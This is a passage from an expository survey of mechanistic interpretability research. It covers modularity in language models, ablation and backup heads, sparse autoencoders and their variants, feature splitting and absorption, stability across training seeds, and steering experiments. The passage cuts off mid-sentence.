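Comparing academic subjects may not reveal a model's modules, because biology and history questions both require recalling a fact and choosing an answer. Han and colleagues instead grouped 46 tasks by the kind of thinking they require, following a division neuroscientists have found in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on these tasks.

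Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, the researchers estimated

importance ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂D/∂a,

where a and a′ are its activations on the two problems and D is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If a neuron's activation differs by 1.5 and each unit changes D by 0.4, replacing one activation with the other should change D by about 0.6. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of every neuron without testing each one separately.

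For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with those from the altered problem and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks.

| Neurons important for | Drop on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
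| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, the damage was about ten times greater within a group than across groups. Setting the activations to zero gave similar results to setting them to their average. A clustering program that sorted the tasks by shared neurons largely recovered the four groups without being given them.

Tasks in the same group also share vocabulary, which could produce a similar pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can represent the words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. This suggests that the divisions in the larger models are related to solving the problems.

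The method may still make models look more modular than they are. A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem gets an importance of zero, even if the model needs it for both. The comparison could therefore miss neurons that process numbers in any context, and such general neurons are the most likely to connect different skills.

Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and code. Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share many more neurons with each other than with physical reasoning, which is consistent with GSM8K performance falling when code neurons are removed. Removing only coding would therefore require separating skills within the same group, which is harder than separating language from reasoning.

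### Searching for modules without choosing the skills first

These studies start with a capability and look for the parts behind it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, worked the other way round. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to each of many text samples, and had an algorithm sort neurons and samples into matching groups. It first moves each neuron to the group that most improves the overall score, then does the same for each sample, and repeats this until nothing moves. The score is

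L = ξ · B,

where ξ is the average activation of neurons on samples in their own group, and B rewards groups of similar size:

B = K / Σₖ (1 / (uₖsₖ)),

with K groups containing uₖ neurons and sₖ samples each.

With ten groups, the algorithm found modules that the researchers could label as programming, mathematics or writing. With 20 groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier using the average activation of each of ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model could identify a sample's category 75% of the time, compared with 71% for groups from an ordinary clustering method.

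The algorithm returns as many groups as researchers request, so finding 10 or 20 doesn't show that the model itself has that many modules. It also assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap. Because it strongly favors groups of equal size, it could merge a small but important module into a larger one. For 100 neurons and 100 samples, two even groups give B = 2,500, while a group of 99 neurons and 99 samples beside a group with one of each gives B ≈ 2. The main experiments show that the groups contain information about a text's topic, but they didn't switch the groups off to test whether a skill depends on its group.

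Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, found much less structure. Their modules were whole weight matrices, seven in each layer of Llama 2 and two related models. They asked ChatGPT which skills the questions in 174 datasets require, and used a pruning program to estimate which matrices matter for each dataset. They linked skills that rely on the same matrices and divided this network into communities. The communities matched human categories such as memory and language no better than chance.

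They also trained only the matrices associated with a group of skills and compared this with training randomly selected matrices. The skill-associated matrices changed more during training, but the models did not become clearly more accurate. Training all the matrices gave the best results.

Whole matrices may be too large a unit to separate, even though a model's individual neurons can be separable. Han and colleagues found that neurons for all four kinds of thinking were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so a single matrix would often serve several of them. Specialised neurons are also finely mixed within each layer. When *Decodable But Not Detachable* divided neurons into blocks of 128 neighbours, every block contained at least one that belonged to a language or to code.

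### Backup parts can hide damage

As described in the first section, a backup part sometimes compensates for a missing one, so ablating a part may not reveal that it matters. Suppose either of two heads can supply a number that a model needs. The model scores 80 if at least one head works and 20 if neither does. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 80, so a researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers the score to 20.

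The Lasso method has the same weakness. If each test switches off a random 2% of heads, a particular pair is off together in about one test in 2,500, so the chance of this happening even once in 100 tests is only about 4%. Heads that harm a task complicate the estimates further. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing them can raise the score, and this gain can offset the loss of a useful head in the same test.

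Retesting the model after each removal helps, because a backup becomes visible once the part it replaces is gone. Bair and colleagues tried this too, using 5,120 evaluations. For rhyming in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads found this way lowered performance by 59.3 points, compared with 43.4 for the five that looked most important in the intact model. For mathematics, the drops were 55.4 and 47.9 points. Backup heads could explain these gaps, but so could other interactions between heads.

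Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every round for the same reason, but this improved their results only slightly. However, their scores depend on how active a neuron is, so they may miss a backup neuron that was always active but became important only after another neuron was removed.

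## How do sparse autoencoders pull features apart?

The experiments in the previous section switched off units built into a model, such as neurons and attention heads. If a model stores its features along overlapping directions, none of these units will match a single feature, so researchers have to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such directions from a trained model's activations, without labels. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will match one of the model's features.

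### From activations to latents and back

Researchers first choose one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the activation vector x at each token. The SAE encodes x into latents and then decodes the latents back into an approximation of x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i, eᵢ is the direction that detects it, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and bᵢ and c are constants. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and constants to minimise

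‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct x by using many latents at once, and the individual directions wouldn't need to be interpretable.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that penalising the number of active latents would provide no useful gradient for training, because a tiny change in a weight almost never changes that number. They also explain why developers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making the description any sparser, by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

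A small example has two dimensions and three latents, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

Suppose the encoder uses the same directions, with all constants at zero. If only the second feature is present, with strength 2, then x = 2d₂ = (−1, 1.732). The dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so after the ReLU the latent activations are 0, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 2d₂, which equals x. The SAE therefore uses one latent to represent a feature that activated both of the model's neurons.

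Other combinations give the same x. The three directions add up to zero, so d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ also equals (−1, 1.732). But the activations in that description total 5 instead of 2, so the penalty is lower for the description with one latent. If the first two features are present together, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct two latents become active, but at half strength, so the reconstruction is only half as long as x.

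Stronger algorithms exist for finding sparse descriptions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) avoided them in *Towards Monosemanticity*, partly because they might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers, so the model should also be able to read anything the encoder can read from the activations.

### What the later versions repair

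The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly. Suppose the correct activation of a latent is 2 and λ is 0.4. The total loss is then (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 1.8. Lowering f from 2 to 1.8 adds a small error but reduces the penalty by more. This effect is called shrinkage. Gated SAEs avoid it by using one calculation to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly, and penalizing only the first. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" reports that gated SAEs often needed about half as many active latents for equally accurate reconstructions, although human raters found the latents no easier to interpret.

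*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the sparsity penalty. Its TopK method keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active latents directly. A fixed k gives a simple token as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens and only the average is fixed.

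JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, learned during training. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The table shows how the three rules treat the same four values. The thresholds in the last row are 0.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before selection | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
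| ReLU | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

JumpReLU can keep a weakly active latent while dropping a more strongly active one, which makes sense if an activation of 0.4 is a clear signal for one latent and 1.2 is background noise for another.

Large SAEs can also have many "dead" latents. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents never became active in 10 million tokens. They reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by starting the encoder and decoder with matching directions and training the dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed.

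Matryoshka SAEs address a problem that sparsity creates. Suppose a model represents code and calculation by two perpendicular directions, and a text contains both at strength 1. Separate latents for the two have a total activation of 2. A single latent for "code with calculation", pointing diagonally between them, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with specialised latents, and a general latent for code may be inactive on texts where it should be active. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct x using only its first group of latents, then again using a larger group that includes the first, and so on. The early latents can't rely on specialised ones that come later, so they tend to stay general. This design assumes that features form a hierarchy from general to specialised, which may not be true of the model.

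### Labelling the latents

An SAE's latents are numbered but not named, and there are often too many for people to inspect. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. A language model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be in other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

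These are the first five latents from an early layer of a small model:

| Description by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The second description sounds as plausible as the others but is useless as a predictor. On average, latents in the early layers scored well above neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may work less well there, or that later latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure doesn't examine.

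A description can also score well because it is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly because it covers every case where the latent is active. But if "stop" appears in 1,000 passages and the latent is active in only 100 of them, the description is wrong nine times out of ten. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

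In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a description fits the text that activates a latent, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. This can reveal a latent that responds to unrelated things, but not a description that is too broad, because Claude rates only passages in which the latent is active.

Such passages easily persuade people too. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a single dimension of the model's final layer. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a direction is more meaningful than a random one.

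### The first results, in 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small Pythia models. One of their latents was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" as the next token. They also used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to …". They made the model answer as if Bob had been Vanessa by replacing the activations of some latents with those from a sentence about Vanessa. This required fewer changes than doing the same by editing principal components.

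Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models in which each neuron responded to only one feature. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still responded to several features. An example with a single on-or-off neuron shows why. Suppose the text contains one of four equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron responds to either of the first two features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

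The team therefore decomposed the model's activations after training instead of changing the model itself. The model had one layer with 512 neurons, and one of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They concluded that its typical latent was interpretable, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model.

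In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial model.

| Latents | Share dead after training |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% |
| 4 million | 35% |
| 34 million | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other latents responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and changing them altered the output in ways that fitted their labels. The researchers selected these successful examples and tuned the strength of each change by hand.

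Reconstruction was still far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. By a more common measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. That measure compares the rise in loss caused by the SAE with the rise caused by setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12 nats, for example, a score of 98.2% would leave a rise of 0.18 nats.

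### Open collections and practical uses

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers now use public collections. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), an early example, has more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, producing it took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (2024) is a similar collection of TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

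Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It uses Matryoshka training, partly to correct flaws in the first Gemma Scope collection. The SAEs and related tools have over a trillion parameters in total, many times more than the models they describe. In one demonstration, the model is asked about its personal preferences and normally replies that it has none. With a group of "pirate" latents switched on, it replies that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. Researchers also use the collection to check the tools themselves. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), for example, tests the collection's labels on different languages, scripts and wordings.

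*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, comes with a practical application and comparisons with other methods. Multilingual models occasionally slip into the wrong language in the middle of an answer. The Qwen team found latents that were much more active on Chinese than on other languages, and saw their values climb over the last few tokens before a model slipped into Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made it less common, but someone would have to do this every time the model runs. The team therefore used the latents during fine-tuning, adding to the usual loss a penalty proportional to

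Σₛ ReLU(aₛ − αₛ).

Here aₛ is the value of language latent s before the SAE selects the largest latents, and αₛ is its average in the language the model should be writing. The training penalty applies only when a latent rises above this average. After training, the model runs without the SAE. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the wrong language.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better of two alternatives | Fine-tuning with the SAE |
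|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The SAE method was best in all six cases, though only barely for Chinese in the larger model. Scores on seven general tests moved by up to about 3 points in either direction, so the change wasn't perfectly isolated. Language is also an easy target because languages separate better than other capabilities, as described in the previous section.

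In a second application, the team looked for safety-related latents that no example in a training set activated, and generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 of these generated examples handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless requests correctly, compared with 72% when the generated examples were not aimed at particular latents. The gain came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests, as the model complied with harmful ones more often, 24% of the time instead of 20%.

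### Describing activations and explaining computation

If an SAE reconstructed a layer almost perfectly, with few active latents and an accurate label for each, it would show that the activations have a sparse, readable description, but not that the model computes with those units. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents gives every possible activation vector its own latent. This SAE would reconstruct everything with one active latent at a time, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

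The reconstruction error also gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that had 593 latents near one such direction. When researchers replaced the activations along that direction with values from other texts, the model's output barely changed, except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations had two latents there.

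Steering provides stronger evidence because it shows that later layers respond to a direction. But the latent may still combine several of the model's own units or capture only part of one. Shi and colleagues would claim that an account describes the model's actual mechanism only if it correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to test whether their latents captured the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models, but left open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

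A latent that controls one behaviour may also control others. The Qwen team found latents whose activation rose sharply when a model became stuck repeating itself. Suppressing them reduced the repetition, and amplifying them caused it. The same latents were active when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test, although the researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve different ones.

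## Do the features that sparse autoencoders find really come apart?

The features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find are only partly separate. Most latents respond to one recognisable property, and many of the common ones reappear when researchers train another SAE. But one property is often spread over several latents, and the pressure for sparsity can hide a general feature inside specific ones. Steering with one latent also usually shifts unrelated properties. When researchers already know which property they want to detect or change, simpler methods tend to work better.

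### Splitting

A feature that has one latent in a small SAE often has several in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for words beginning with L in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital.

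They detected splits with linear probes limited to a few latents. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it detects) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They counted a split when adding one more latent to the probe raised F1 by more than 0.03.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find and a researcher may even prefer them separate. But anyone who wants to remove a feature has to find all its pieces. Latents can also be divided further. In 2024, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Researchers who divide a network's weights instead of its activations claim to avoid splitting altogether.

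### Absorption

A more serious problem arises when one feature always comes with another. Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", is present in 10% of inputs, and a child feature, such as the word "short", is present in 1%, always together with the parent. The table compares two ways of representing these features with two latents.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents if each feature has its own | Active latents with absorption |
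|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per input | | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the last column, the second latent's direction is the sum of the parent's and the child's, and the first latent stays off whenever the second is on. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the tangled one is sparser, so training favours it. An L1 penalty also favours it, for the reason given in the previous section's example of code with calculation.

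Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it stayed off for "short", and a latent for that specific word came on instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

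They also reproduced absorption in a small simulation with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent, but still recovered the other two features perfectly.

Absorption affects attempts to read, change or remove a feature. Switching off the "starts with S" latent leaves the first-letter information intact for "short", because the "short" latent carries that information. Switching off the "short" latent therefore removes the first letter along with the word. A latent for deception could also fail to activate on some cases of deception without anyone noticing, since researchers usually inspect only the passages where a latent is active.

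Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or fewer active latents. They probably undercount it, because they include only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. No SAE matched a linear probe at recognising first letters.

Matryoshka SAEs, described in the previous section, are one attempt to fix this. According to *HiPACE* (2026), they did best on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, when a moderate number of latents was active. *C²R* (2026) instead proposes an extra training penalty. With this penalty, the SAE absorbed rare letters such as Q, J and X in fewer than 10% of cases, no more often than common letters.

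### Do larger SAEs solve the problem?

Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They start from the assumption that a model's representation of an input x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

in which each a is a fixed direction and at most K of the M strengths z are above zero for any input. They call these features atoms. They proved that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, and their directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, no other exact description uses fewer active directions per input. Any exact description with a shorter list of directions must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

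A real SAE is too small to hold every atom and its reconstructions are imperfect. A second theorem therefore covers SAEs with only m latents. If the SAE is trained well and has the right number of active latents, it should recover atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a small vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space with the single word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better as soon as the two sometimes occur apart.

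To test the theory, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity, the dot product of the directions scaled to length 1, was at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the figure was at most 15%.

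The theory also predicts that parent features lost to splitting will return in larger SAEs. The researchers found an example among latents for words beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for the "begins with a" feature was active on words with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
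| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the "a" direction. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones.

The general latent may have come back because the largest SAE could use more latents per text, rather than because it was larger. It could use 128, while the smaller SAEs could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller ones use 128 too, the dip disappeared. This fits the count above, since absorption saves an active latent, which helps little when an SAE already has enough of them.

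Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs for language models' residual streams, while Peng and colleagues tested text-embedding models and left residual streams to future work. Peng and colleagues' matching rule is also fairly loose, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, although two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close. In their comparison of the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) had similar activations, which gives limited support to their suggestion that different models may be built from the same atoms.

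### Does a second training run find the same latents?

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, SAEs trained from different random seeds should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data with different seeds. They matched the latents in each pair of SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its match. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

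Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable properties that another one would find.

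The latents that fail to reappear seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

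The average latent in this study had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The comparable figures from Paulo and Belrose are 42% and 30%. Part of the gap may come from the matching rules, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also used a different model and smaller SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs overlap more.

Instability can be a form of the rotation problem from the first section. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual unstable directions differed between runs, each run's set covered much the same part of the activation space. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a latent for one of the confined features had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The SAEs could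 find the plane but not a unique set of directions within it. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

Feature stability depends heavily on the number of active latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three settings and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs.

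| Active latents per token | Stable latents |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At the last setting, most latents were almost never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. Allowing more active latents reduces the incentive for absorption, but all three studies of random seeds found that it also makes the results less reproducible. Peng and colleagues' theory requires a suitable number of active latents, and nobody knows in advance the right number for a given model.

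Lim and colleagues also found that a single training run is often enough to predict which latents are stable. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In comparisons of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was closer to its neighbours about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to offer many alternative directions. They suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every training run needs to cover.

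Researchers can also build a more reproducible SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, built an SAE from the ones that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Automated interpretability scores don't always distinguish a trained network's SAE latents from an untrained network's, even though the untrained network hasn't learned any concepts and its latents should be much harder to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe the latents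 and test its descriptions. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

This is probably because a random network still preserves information about its input. Every occurrence of the word "lion" starts from the same vector, and random layers turn similar vectors into similar outputs, so an SAE can find a latent for "lion" even though the network has learned nothing about lions. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

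The scores did not capture one difference between the latents. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas, while in the random networks they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a good average score is not enough evidence that SAEs have found something the model learned, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

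Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds gives a clearer answer. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the latents could still score highly for interpretability.

### What the latents leave out

With the SAE from the previous section inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. This doesn't mean it lost 90% of its abilities, because each further improvement in prediction takes much more compute than the last. But the lost improvements may include the advanced skills that researchers most want to understand.

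The missing part matters for removal too. To avoid damaging the model when they change a latent, researchers usually add the reconstruction error back:

h′ = D(f′) + (h − D(f)).

Here h is the original activation vector, f contains its latents, f′ contains the latents after the change, and D is the decoder. The bracketed term is the part of h that the SAE failed to capture, and it stays unchanged. If part of a capability depends on that remainder, switching off every relevant latent leaves that part in place.

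Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, including designs that reduce this error. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that it is unclear what researchers can conclude about an SAE's capabilities from a smaller but non-zero error.

### Changing one property at a time

The experiment by Mueller and colleagues, introduced in the first section, directly tests whether latents can be used to control properties separately. They generated their 382,884 training sentences from a grammar, so they could vary how often any two of the four properties occurred together, for example by pairing science with positive sentiment. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

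Disentanglement was high by the DCI measures from the first section, but completeness was low because each property was spread over many latents. For most types of SAE, giving a probe more than about ten latents didn't help much. Probes trained directly on the model's activations detected the properties considerably better than the best single latents did. Most methods, including these probes, got worse once two properties were correlated above 0.5 in the training sentences.

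For steering, the researchers needed the latent with the most influence on each property, which isn't necessarily the one that detects it best. They estimated how much each latent contributed to a probe's reading in the model's final layer, and chose the latent with the largest contribution. They set it to five times its normal maximum and measured how the final-layer readings changed. The selectivity of a latent is

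S = (size of the change in the target) / (sum of the sizes of the changes in unrelated properties).

Suppose the target is the subject area "news" and the unrelated values are two voices, two tenses and three sentiments, seven in all. If steering changes the target by 2 and each of the others by 1, then S = 2/7, or about 0.29. A second score, independence, compares how much a property responds to its own latent with how much it responds to the latents for all the other properties. The table gives average scores for SAEs trained on sentences in which the properties were almost uncorrelated. The shift SAE in the last row learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

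| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Shift | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

By these averages, the side effects together were three or four times as large as the intended effect, though each was typically smaller than the intended effect. Some latents did much better, and the most selective one in Gemma-2-2B's TopK SAE scored 1.21. Strong correlations in the training sentences didn't make steering consistently worse. The highest averages, 0.42 for independence and 0.62 for selectivity, came from a shift SAE trained with a correlation of 0.9.

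Mueller and colleagues then steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They conclude that the latents act on disjoint subspaces of the activation space, but each latent still affected several properties.

A small example shows how both can be true. Let latent A add to the first of two activations and latent B to the second, so their directions are perpendicular. Suppose that later layers compute

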